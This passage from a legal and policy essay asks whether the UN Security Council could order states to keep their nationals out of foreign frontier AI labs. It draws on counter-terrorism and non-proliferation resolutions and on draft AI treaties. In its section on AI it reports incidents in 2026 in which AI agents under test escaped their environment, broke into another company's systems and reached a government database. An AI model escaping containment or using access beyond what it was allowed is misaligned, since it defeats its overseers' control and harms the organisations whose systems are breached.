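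| Chinese travel approval for AI staff | Skill | Permit; penalty unknown | National |

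## May the Security Council make general law for every state?

Sanctions on North Korea bind every state, but they concern one country, and the Council could lift them if that country gave up its weapons. A duty to keep nationals out of foreign AI labs would probably have to cover labs in any state outside the agreement, for as long as the agreement lasted. Lawyers call a resolution of this kind legislative. According to Hou's *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, such resolutions are binding, apply to all states, and are abstract, meaning that they do not depend on a particular incident. Resolution 2178 has all three features, and lawyers disagree about whether the Council had the power to adopt it.

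### From terrorist money to weapons of mass destruction

Before September 2001, the Council had treated terrorism as a threat to the peace only in particular situations, such as the Taliban's sheltering of terrorists in Afghanistan. Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing and recruitment, treated international terrorism in general as such a threat. According to Musmeci (2023), in *Taking Stock*, the United States prepared the text, consulted only the other permanent members beforehand and gave no one else a chance to comment before the vote. He attributes the lack of protest to this procedure and to the mood after the attacks.

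Resolution 1540 took longer. President George W. Bush asked for it in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, American officials took nearly three months to write a draft, three more to persuade the other permanent members and another month to win over the rest of the Council. They wanted a vote in April 2004, before Pakistan took over the Council's presidency in May.

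The first three paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *S/RES/1540 (2004)* set out its core duties. States must not support non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess, transport or use these weapons, and they must secure related materials and control their export. The American representative described non-state actors as those whom the state has not authorised. The resolution therefore does not cover a chemist who goes abroad to work in a foreign government's weapons programme, and a rule copied from it would not cover a researcher at an AI lab that the host state had licensed.

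### The open debate of 2004

Six days before the vote, the Council held an open debate at the request of Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the record of the morning session, shows wide support for keeping these weapons from terrorists and much unease about how the Council meant to do it.

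Pakistan's ambassador questioned whether the Council had any right to tell states what laws to pass. He thought the danger was real but not imminent, and therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He also doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold a veto should oversee other countries' weapons controls. India's ambassador complained of the Council's "increasing tendency" to legislate for the world, and said India would accept no duties from treaties it had not signed. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had reason to fear that the Council would impose parts of that treaty on it.

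Iran's representative said more bluntly, in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, that the Charter had not given the Council authority to act as "a global legislature". South Africa's representative called any such far-reaching authority unjust and unsustainable, according to the United Nations' summary of his speech in *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. He also pointed out that controls on dangerous materials could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics.

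Other states accepted the resolution as an exception. Algeria's ambassador said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but it could act because no binding international standards existed. Switzerland's ambassador would allow such a role only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need, and wanted the Council to treat the rules as provisional and review them. Singapore's ambassador thought a treaty would be ideal but might take years to negotiate. Spain, one of the sponsors, openly described the Council as legislating for the entire international community.

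The sponsors revised the text three times, adding a reference to disarmament and making clear that no state would have to join a treaty. Pakistan then voted for the resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously. Pakistan's ambassador still maintained, at the Council's meeting on 28 April, that it "cannot legislate for the world".

The Council created a committee to follow up on Resolution 1540 and called upon states to report to it on what they had done. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by a disarmament group, describes reporting as an obligation, but the Council only asked for it. The great majority of states have sent at least one report, but this is a fairly weak measure of success because a state can report that it has done very little. According to a footnote in Wang (2025), *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, the committee's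 2016 review counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the UN's 193 members. The committee was supposed to last two years, but the Council has kept extending its mandate, most recently until 2032.

### The case for the power

Article 39 does not require a threat to the peace to come from one state or one event and, as Hou finds, nothing in the Charter prevents the Council from responding to such a threat with legislation. But an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, so the lack of a prohibition does not settle whether the Council may legislate.

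The international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the scope of Article 41 in the case of Dusko Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who was the first person to stand trial there. Tadić's lawyers argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal, which it had done in 1993, because Article 41 does not mention courts. In 1995 the tribunal's appeals chamber rejected the argument. It held that the measures listed in the article are only examples, and that the article requires only that a measure not involve force. Defenders of legislative resolutions reason that if the Council can create a criminal court under Article 41, it can surely order states to pass criminal laws.

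The *Tadić* decision is good authority that the Security Council can choose unusual means of dealing with a particular conflict, but it does not quite show that the Council may make general law for every state. The tribunal dealt with the wars in one region, so the judges did not have to consider a danger defined in general terms. When the UN Secretary-General proposed the tribunal, he stressed that the judges would apply existing law and that the Council would not be legislating. The appeals chamber itself observed that the UN system has no legislature in the technical sense.

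The argument from urgency persuaded Singapore and several other states in 2004. It was stronger in 2001, when only four states had joined the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing and waiting for the rest could have taken years. Urgency can justify adopting rules quickly, but it does not explain why they should stay in force for decades. Switzerland suggested a provisional regime, but the Council did not take up the suggestion.

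Musmeci's own argument relies on what states did afterwards. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the later practice of a treaty's parties can help establish what the treaty means. The International Court of Justice used this reasoning to interpret the veto. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the court held that a permanent member could abstain without blocking a resolution, because states had long accepted this.

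Musmeci agrees with the critics that the Charter originally confined the Council to particular situations, but he thinks states have since accepted a wider reading of Article 41. He finds no objection to the Council's law-making in the speeches on the 2014 to 2019 resolutions. More than 100 states sponsored Resolution 2178, 66 sponsored Resolution 2396 on returnees and passenger data, and 69 sponsored Resolution 2462 on terrorist financing. Algeria, India and Pakistan, which had questioned the Council's role in 2004, welcomed the 2014 measures as an appropriate response.

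A state can sponsor a resolution without agreeing that the Council may legislate, and the speeches came after the vote. Musmeci also suspects that the missing definition of terrorism made the resolutions more attractive to some governments. He treats poor compliance as quiet protest. According to UN monitors, only 65 states were generally complying with the rules on passenger data by 2019, though many of the others lacked the money or expertise to comply. Even so, acceptance by states is probably the best argument for the Council's power to legislate, because international law depends more on what governments accept than on why they accept it. Musmeci limits his conclusion to terrorism, since states had been much less willing to accept Resolution 1540.

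### The case against

Critics of a Council power to make general law start from the division of work between UN bodies. Article 13 of the Charter gives the General Assembly the task of encouraging the development of international law, while the Council's job is to keep the peace. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi described the Council's expansion in the 1990s as the police entering the temple. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Assembly cannot bind states either, so if the Council may not make general law, only treaties can.

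Most critics would accept the same rules in a treaty, because a state chooses which treaties to join. Defenders reply that every UN member agreed, under Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions, including those it dislikes. That is true, but states gave that agreement expecting the Council to deal with crises. McKeever (2021), in *Revisiting Security Council action on terrorism*, gives an example involving airline passenger data. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards on this data, and a state that finds a standard impracticable can notify the organisation and not follow it. In 2017 the Council ordered every state to require the data in line with those standards. This removed a choice that governments had under the aviation treaty, without any amendment to the treaty.

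The Security Council's fifteen members make these decisions for all 193 UN member states. McKeever counts 36 elected members between 2014 and 2019, the years of the Council's busiest law-making on terrorism. Adding the five permanent members makes 41, so about 150 states never had a vote in those years. The permanent members can also veto any rule they do not want to follow. The ambassador of the Philippines said in the 2004 debate that "those who are bound should be heard". Open debates and informal talks let other states be heard, but do not give them a vote.

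The last objection is that a threat defined in the abstract never ends. When the Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 over the Lockerbie bombing, it specified what Libya had to do and set a date for review. No government can end terrorism in general by meeting the Council's demands. Resolution 1373 is still in force after 25 years, and repealing it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

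The Council could avoid this problem by including an end date, as it did in 2002 in Resolution 1422, which Wang also discusses as an example of Council law-making. The resolution asked the International Criminal Court not to proceed for 12 months against peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court. Many governments objected. The Council renewed the measure once, and in 2004 the United States gave up seeking another renewal because it lacked the votes. The measure needed a new vote to continue, so its opponents did not have to overcome a veto to end it.

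### Has the Council stopped?

Wang concludes that the Council has no legislative power. According to Wang, the Council learned from Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided legislative resolutions in the past decade, and changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand this role.

The claim about the past decade does not fit the record on terrorism. McKeever finds that the Council's law-making after the rise of Islamic State far exceeded its law-making after 2001. He lists 16 terrorism resolutions from 2014 to 2019, seven of them under Chapter VII, though not all seven are legislative. Musmeci counts four legislative resolutions in the same years. Two of them, Resolutions 2396 and 2462, were adopted in the decade before Wang's article appeared, and both place general duties on every state with no end date.

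Wang is more convincing about other subjects and about the years since March 2019, when Musmeci's list ends. Wang refers to two drafts that failed in 2024. In April, Russia vetoed a draft by the United States and Japan on keeping nuclear weapons out of space, and in May the Council rejected a rival Russian draft on weapons in space. Both drafts dealt with a dangerous technology and the permanent members' own military plans, and the five are much less likely to agree on these than on terrorism.

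The disagreement between Wang and Musmeci matters less for existing resolutions. Wang describes them as a *détournement de pouvoir*, the use of a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for, but still accepts that they bind states. Musmeci allows states to disregard a resolution they consider contrary to the Charter, but only as a last resort. No court can annul a Council resolution, so a government that thinks the Council has exceeded its powers can do little except refuse to comply. African states did this in 1998, when they declared they would stop applying the sanctions on Libya. Refusing is safer for a large group of states than for one acting alone.

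### A law with no treaty behind it

Defenders of Resolution 2178 often present it as a repetition of Resolution 1373, but a comment on Just Security argues that the comparison is misleading. By 2001 the General Assembly had already adopted the 1999 convention against terrorist financing, though few states had ratified it. Rather than wait for more ratifications, the Council used Resolution 1373 to impose similar duties on every state. The convention came into force in April 2002 and almost every state has since joined it, so nearly all governments have now consented to rules that the Council first imposed on them.

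No such treaty existed for foreign terrorist fighters. The Council wrote the travel offence itself, and states had nothing to ratify. The comment calls Resolution 2178 "far worse" than its predecessor for the international rule of law.

The distinction is good but not absolute. The Security Council did not simply copy the 1999 convention, since it left out the description of terrorist acts. The Council of Europe's 2015 protocol, a treaty that followed Resolution 2178, shows that states in at least one region could have negotiated the offence themselves within a year or so. Worldwide negotiations would have been harder. The UN's members have tried for decades to agree on a general convention against terrorism, without success, mainly because they cannot agree on whom it should cover.

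An AI agreement would be closer to the situation of 2001 if its members had negotiated a do-not-assist rule before going to the Council. The Council would then be extending an existing treaty to states that had not joined it. That would answer the objection that there is no underlying treaty, but those states might well resent it, as India did in 2004.

### Does the resolution bind the traveller?

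The Council directly addressed foreign terrorist fighters when it demanded that they disarm and cease all terrorist acts. Anne Peters, an international lawyer whom Musmeci cites, reads this demand as the legal basis for a duty on everyone not to commit terrorist acts. The International Court of Justice gave this kind of reading some support in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, which accepted that the Council can create duties for people and groups that are not states if the wording and circumstances show that it meant to.

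The counterargument is that under Article 25 only UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and individuals are not members. Peters' reading also depends on the demand to disarm and stop terrorism, while the rules about travel, recruitment and border checks are addressed to states. A man who flies to Turkey to join Islamic State therefore commits the travel offence only if a state has put it into its own law, and no international court would try him for ignoring the Council's demand. The dispute made little difference to prosecutors. Similarly, a researcher who joined a foreign AI lab could be prosecuted only by states that had made it a crime.

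### Why states accepted Resolution 2178

| Resolution | Earlier treaty or standard | Sponsors | Other states' chance to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1373 (2001), terrorist financing | 1999 convention, then with four parties | United States and allies | After the vote |
| 1540 (2004), weapons and non-state actors | Weapons treaties, which deal mainly with states | Some Council members | Open debate before the vote |
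| 2178 (2014), foreign terrorist fighters | None | 104 states | After the vote |
| 2396 (2017), returnees and passenger data | Aviation standard that states could decline | 66 states | After the vote |
| 2462 (2019), terrorist financing | 1999 convention, by then almost universal | 69 states | After the vote |

The Council adopted all five resolutions unanimously, so unanimity cannot explain why states resisted Resolution 1540 and welcomed Resolution 2178, though it helped in 2014 by showing that no major power objected. Formal consultation does not explain the difference either. Non-members had a full debate in 2004, whereas in 2014, as the Just Security comment notes, Obama was the only person to speak before the vote. The informal talks that produced 104 sponsors for Resolution 2178 probably did more to make governments feel that it was partly theirs.

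The subject seems to have mattered most. Governments already condemned the conduct the Council wanted them to punish, and few had anything to lose by punishing it, since no lawful industry depended on it. They condemned nuclear terrorism just as strongly in 2004, but Resolution 1540 also required controls on materials that factories, hospitals and universities used every day, and it touched on an old dispute about disarmament. A duty to keep people out of foreign AI labs would be more like Resolution 1540 in this respect, because it would restrict skilled work that many governments want to encourage.

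## Would the Security Council treat frontier AI as a threat to the peace?

Before the Security Council could order every state to keep its nationals out of foreign AI labs, it would have to find under Article 39 that frontier AI threatens the peace. The law would probably allow that finding, because the Charter does not define a threat to the peace and the Council has recognised some unusual ones. Getting the votes would be much harder. The United States, which has a veto and most of the leading labs, told the Council in September 2026 that it rejects international control of AI.

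### Past findings

In the *Tadić* case, the judges upheld the Council's power to create a criminal tribunal and called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept" than a legal one. They added that the Council must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. No court seems to have rejected a finding for exceeding those limits, so past findings are the best guide to what governments would accept.

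The Council's 2001 finding on terrorism followed attacks that had killed thousands of people. Its 2004 finding on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was based mainly on what might happen, as no terrorist had ever set off a nuclear weapon.

The Ebola finding is the strangest of the three and in some ways the most useful for AI, because it shows that a threat to the peace need not be intended by anyone. In Resolution 2177, adopted six days before the resolution on foreign terrorist fighters, the Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. More than 2,400 people had died, and the Council feared that the disease would cause unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war. But the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. It mostly urged states to send help, and even called on them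 to lift travel restrictions. The resolution is therefore a good precedent for finding that an accident threatens the peace, but a poor one for ordering states to respond.

*Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the meaning of AI for Article 39 as "underdeveloped". According to the paper, the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. The paper is mainly about AI in war, and a civilian lab that has attacked nobody is even further from the cases the Council usually handles.

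### What the Council might find about AI

The most concrete evidence comes from incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests.

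These incidents are fairly weak examples of threats to the peace. Nobody died, and in the best-known case one American company's software broke into another American company, which is a matter for American police. One case did cross a border, since *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Even this might be only a national security problem. Natalia Moroz, an expert quoted in *Санкции усугубляют цифровое неравенство и ограничивают доступ к ИИ* by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, argues that the Council should consider dangers to international peace separately from dangers to individual states. The distinction is sound, regardless of the source. The incidents would probably be more useful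 to the Council as evidence that worse ones will follow.

Misuse of AI would be the easiest basis for finding a threat to the peace. France argued in September that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, and that this brings AI within the Council's responsibilities. The argument closely follows the 2004 finding, and few governments would want to defend terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons.

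A finding that misuse of AI threatens the peace would not easily support a ban on working at foreign labs. If the threat is terrorists using AI models, the Council can order states to control who uses the models, and Resolution 1540 already requires states to forbid them to make biological weapons. To justify barring engineers from a lab, the Council would also have to believe that the lab would let dangerous models reach terrorists. This is plausible for a lab that publishes its models for anyone to download, but much less so for one that keeps them on its own servers and screens its customers.

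According to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told a Council debate on new technology and maritime security that scientific advances are not in themselves a threat to international peace and become one only in the wrong hands. On that view, the Council could act against terrorists who use AI but not against a company that develops it.

A ban on working for foreign labs would fit best with a finding about loss of control, because developing the system would then itself be the danger, regardless of who did it or why. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council in September that "the dangers are real and imminent". The word "imminent" matters legally because Pakistan argued in 2004 that only an imminent danger counts as a threat to the peace. A few days before Bengio spoke, his panel had concluded that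 the July incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably keep such agents under control, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

Governments could object that the threat from frontier AI is speculative, whereas the victims of Ebola could be counted. That is fair but probably not decisive, since nuclear terrorism was also a forecast when the Council acted on it in 2004. A better objection is that if building frontier AI threatens the peace, it does so in California as much as anywhere else. A finding aimed only at labs outside an AI agreement would have to rest on what those labs lack, such as inspections and limits on training. A similar inequality has existed in the Council for decades, since the five states that can veto its measures on nuclear weapons all have them.

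### Four years of meetings

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. At the first meeting, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States objected to its use for censorship and repression, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. South Korea's president chaired an open debate on AI in September 2025.

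That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. They promised to "remain seized" of the subject, the Council's term for keeping it under review, but took no position on how anyone should govern AI. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, attributed their caution to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should deal with AI at all.

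France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue). Amodei said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough to be important questions for the Council. His statement was useful support for France because companies rarely tell the Council that their products belong on its agenda.

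The speakers wanted much less than a personnel ban, and none of their proposals concerned where researchers may work. In Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and Altman for common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Delangue warned against concentrating AI in a few companies and countries, and wanted more open-source tools. A rule that kept skilled people out of most countries' labs would do nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

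Latvia convened another open debate on 24 November, about resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Much of it concerned weapons. Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that the Council had a special duty to stop rivalry over new technology from destabilising international peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He had called for such a framework a day earlier in Barbados, with a deadline of one year, but he addressed that call to UN member states in general. He does not seem to have asked the Council to impose a framework.

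At the November debate, India and Saudi Arabia both warned about terrorists using AI. India's ambassador also warned that new technology must not deepen existing inequalities, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). If the Council ever adopts binding rules on AI, terrorist misuse is the most likely subject, because governments with little else in common already worry about it.

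The Council's new informal expert group on technology met for the first time on 18 November (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). A formal body would be harder to create because, according to the New York University paper, the permanent members lack the consensus for one, or even for a separate agenda item on AI. No draft Council resolution on frontier AI seems to have become public since the September meeting.

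### Where the permanent members stand

The United States has taken the clearest position, which amounts to a case against a legislative resolution on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He said much the same a year later, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that Americans' own representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other governments "should do the same" for their people.

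China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). But he also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Washington has already used a rule about American staff against Chinese chip factories, so Beijing would probably suspect that a worldwide rule about AI staff had the same purpose. It might think differently if it had helped write the rule and its own labs were part of the agreement.

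Russia objects to the Council making such decisions. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report that its deputy ambassador said in September that states should decide for themselves how to keep AI under human control, and that international talks should be inclusive and proceed by consensus. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that Russia's UN mission also said Western countries predominate in the Council and might use it to impose a self-serving approach on everyone else. This complaint is odd because Russia can veto any measure the Council tries to impose.

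In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave the prevention of disaster to private companies. He called for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and a single set of global principles and standards. He mentioned Britain's G20 presidency as the place to pursue AI next year, but did not propose binding Council rules. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, went further, comparing the moment to the start of the atomic age and urging states to write rules together within the UN.

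The last column of this table is an estimate from these speeches, since the Council has never voted on such a duty.

| Permanent member | Well-known AI developers | Where it wants AI rules made | Likely vote now on a duty to keep nationals out of labs outside an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | National law | Against |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba | International cooperation, including its own governance initiative | Against, or abstain |
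| Russia | Sber, Yandex | National law and talks by consensus | Against |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind | Common standards, pursued partly through the G20 | Abstain |
| France | Mistral AI | The UN | In favour, if French labs were safe |

### Support outside the five

Many other governments want international oversight. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a statement signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed, and of its elected members in 2026, only Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia did.

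The statement is not binding and does not ask anyone to slow down. In SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, says he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it is tied to the UN. Norway's prime minister hoped the G7 and G20 would take it up, which suggests that even the sponsors do not expect much from the Council soon.

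Russia has chosen to pursue AI in the General Assembly. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI in November despite Western opposition. Such a resolution would not be binding, but the split shows that governments are far from the kind of agreement on AI that they reached on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014.

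### The veto

Four of the five permanent members have AI developers of some international importance, and Russia hopes to. Any of the five could veto a duty that would deprive its own companies of foreign staff. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling the dispute peacefully, but not when it votes on decisions under Chapter VII. If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, it could therefore block a resolution meant to keep French and Indian engineers out of California.

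Permanent members also use the veto to protect friendly states, as Russia did when it vetoed the panels that monitored sanctions on North Korea and Iran. If a Gulf monarchy outside the agreement had a lab that ran on American chips and investment, Washington might treat the lab as partly American and protect it. A Russian partner in Central Asia could expect similar help from Moscow.

So the Council could impose the duty only against labs that no permanent member protects. This is a serious limit, because the labs most worth staffing are in countries that can veto a resolution, but it leaves some possible targets. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and a state that obtained them against the wishes of both Washington and Beijing would have few protectors left. A resolution would still be useful against such a state, since it would oblige countries such as Brazil and Nigeria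 to stop their nationals from joining its labs.

The permanent members would also need four of the ten elected members to reach nine votes, so any seven of those ten could block the duty by withholding their votes. Many developing countries fear that a few rich states will keep AI for themselves. They might ask why the Council should tell their engineers where to work while the permanent members' labs kept developing it. An offer of access to AI services or scientific training might win them over, but a text of prohibitions alone would probably win few of their votes.

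### What might change the votes

The Council can move fast after a disaster, as it did in 2001 with Resolution 1373. An AI disaster would have the best chance of producing a similar resolution if it killed many people in several countries and investigators could trace it to a lab that neither the United States nor China wished to defend. The incidents of 2026 met neither condition. They came from American companies, and the United States did not change its position.

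Even a very large shock may not lead the Council to find a threat to the peace. It adopted its first resolution on COVID-19 in July 2020, when the disease had killed about half a million people. Members had argued for more than three months, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. The Council then said only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace, which stops short of a finding under Article 39. It had used the stronger wording, "threat to international peace and security", for Ebola, which killed far fewer people but did not divide the great powers. If a dangerous system escaped from a Chinese or American lab, the two governments might well spend months blaming each other.

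An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably do more than an accident to move the Council. In September the two governments held their first dialogue on AI under the present American administration and agreed on a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Washington, he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. A notification system does not limit what labs may build, but it gives officials on both sides a reason to keep meeting. American policy may also change with the next president, since under Trump's predecessor, in December 2024, the American secretary of state chaired the Council's meeting on AI.

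The Council has often turned a bargain between powerful states into law for every state. The 2016 resolution on North Korean ships' crews followed about eight weeks of talks, mostly between the United States and China. In July 2015 the Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal six days after the parties concluded it. If Washington and Beijing signed an AI agreement and asked the Council to support it with a duty on every state, Britain and France would probably go along, especially if they had joined the agreement. Russia would then have to decide whether to veto alone, and might prefer to abstain in return for a concession, perhaps an exemption for its own labs.

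## How would the duty be written for staff of AI labs?

The MIRI team's draft agreement of November 2025 is the fullest text available. Two of its fifteen articles deal with researchers. Article VIII sets out what they may not do, and Article IX describes how governments would check that they comply.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article VIII covers "Restricted Research", which Scher and colleagues define as research that would materially advance the world towards ASI or make the agreement harder to verify. They list four kinds: better methods of training general-purpose AI, training methods that spread the work over many sites or evade the limits on computing power, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. A technical body would sort restricted research into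 "Controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "Banned" research, which they must prohibit.

The do-not-assist rule in paragraph 4 is that "Parties to the Agreement must not assist, encourage, or share Banned Research". The examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. They do not include taking a job, though "supervising" describes much of what a senior researcher does. The notes apply the rule to a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government is responsible for the part done under its authority, so nobody can escape the ban by dividing a project across countries.

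The rule binds "Parties", which are states. Paragraph 3 requires each party to prevent banned research "by any entity within its jurisdiction", and it is debatable whether this covers a Canadian at a lab in an outside state. Canada has the right to make laws for its citizens abroad, but treaties often use "jurisdiction" to mean territory that a state controls. In its post on outside states, MIRI says the duties "travel with people and organizations" and bind the parties "and their persons" anywhere, but Article VIII does not contain those words. A government that did not want to restrict its emigrants could therefore claim to have complied.

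Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by requiring each member to extend its criminal law to prohibited activities that its nationals undertake anywhere. An AI agreement could copy that wording almost unchanged.

Article IX has the same gap. It requires each party to have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and sets penalties strong enough to deter "domestic researchers and organizations". To check on one another, the United States and China could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, with an official from the researcher's home state present. The technical body could also monitor these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Employment records might show that someone had left for a foreign lab, but an interviewer cannot then summon them.

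The precedent Scher and colleagues cite for offering jobs as well as threatening punishment is the International Science and Technology Center, which has helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work since 1994. In a footnote, they make the much harsher suggestion that members might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to build ASI at the expense of everyone else. Few researchers would fit that description, since most of those who hope to build ASI believe it will do good.

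### Other drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a nearly identical do-not-assist rule. It restricts more research, including all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning, and provides for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. A new international agency would conduct the interviews, under a council of fifteen states that includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and takes most decisions by majority. The draft does not mention nationals abroad either, perhaps because its writers are, as they acknowledge, "not well-versed in international law".

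*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an earlier and much shorter treaty. Members would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Each would be responsible for regulating developers under its jurisdiction, but the treaty has no do-not-assist rule. Members would have to report to the Security Council any individual or group they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI. A government could report an emigrant researcher under this rule, but it would have no duty to forbid her to go.

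### Whom the offence would cover

These drafts leave the gap open, but paragraph 6(a) of United Nations Resolution 2178 could be rewritten for AI. The new version should still cover a state's nationals and anyone else who sets out from its territory. It should also cover permanent residents, as Australia's law on training foreign militaries does, because many researchers at leading labs are immigrants. This addition would help less than it seems to, because the United States would have little claim to regulate the work of an Indian engineer who gave up her American residence and went home to a lab in Bangalore.

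The limit on destinations would have to go, because it would exempt every researcher who went home to work.

A host state could also free an Indian engineer from India's ban by granting her citizenship, because citizens of India, like those of China and Japan, generally lose their nationality when they voluntarily acquire another. India could keep applying the offence for some years after she changed nationality, but it would then be punishing a foreigner for work that was lawful in her own country, and few other governments would help.

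### Which act to punish

An AI offence should not be based on travel, because researchers fly abroad for conferences and family visits, and they can do much of their work for a foreign lab from home. An offence of employment would be better, but a lab could get around it by hiring a researcher as a contractor, paying her through a staffing company or giving her shares.

It seems best to punish the work itself, meaning technical work for the lab or advice and training for its staff, whether remote or in person, paid or unpaid. This is closer to the Security Council's ban on technical services to North Korea than to Resolution 2178. Remote work is also the easiest kind to police, because the home state's police can reach both the person and her laptop.

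The MIRI draft also bans publishing, which I would leave out of an offence aimed at staff. A published paper reaches labs everywhere, which is a different problem from a person joining a foreign lab, and a ban would face constitutional objections in some countries. Scher and colleagues note that in 1979 the American government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a restriction was constitutional.

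Signing an employment contract is the nearest equivalent of attempted travel. Applying for a job or attending an interview should not count, because many applicants change their minds.

States would also need versions of paragraphs 6(b) and 6(c), which cover people who pay for or organise a journey. Recruiters may be easier to stop than researchers, because a headhunter in London who approaches fifty engineers for a foreign lab has to be easy to find and has more to lose if he cannot go home.

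### Which labs

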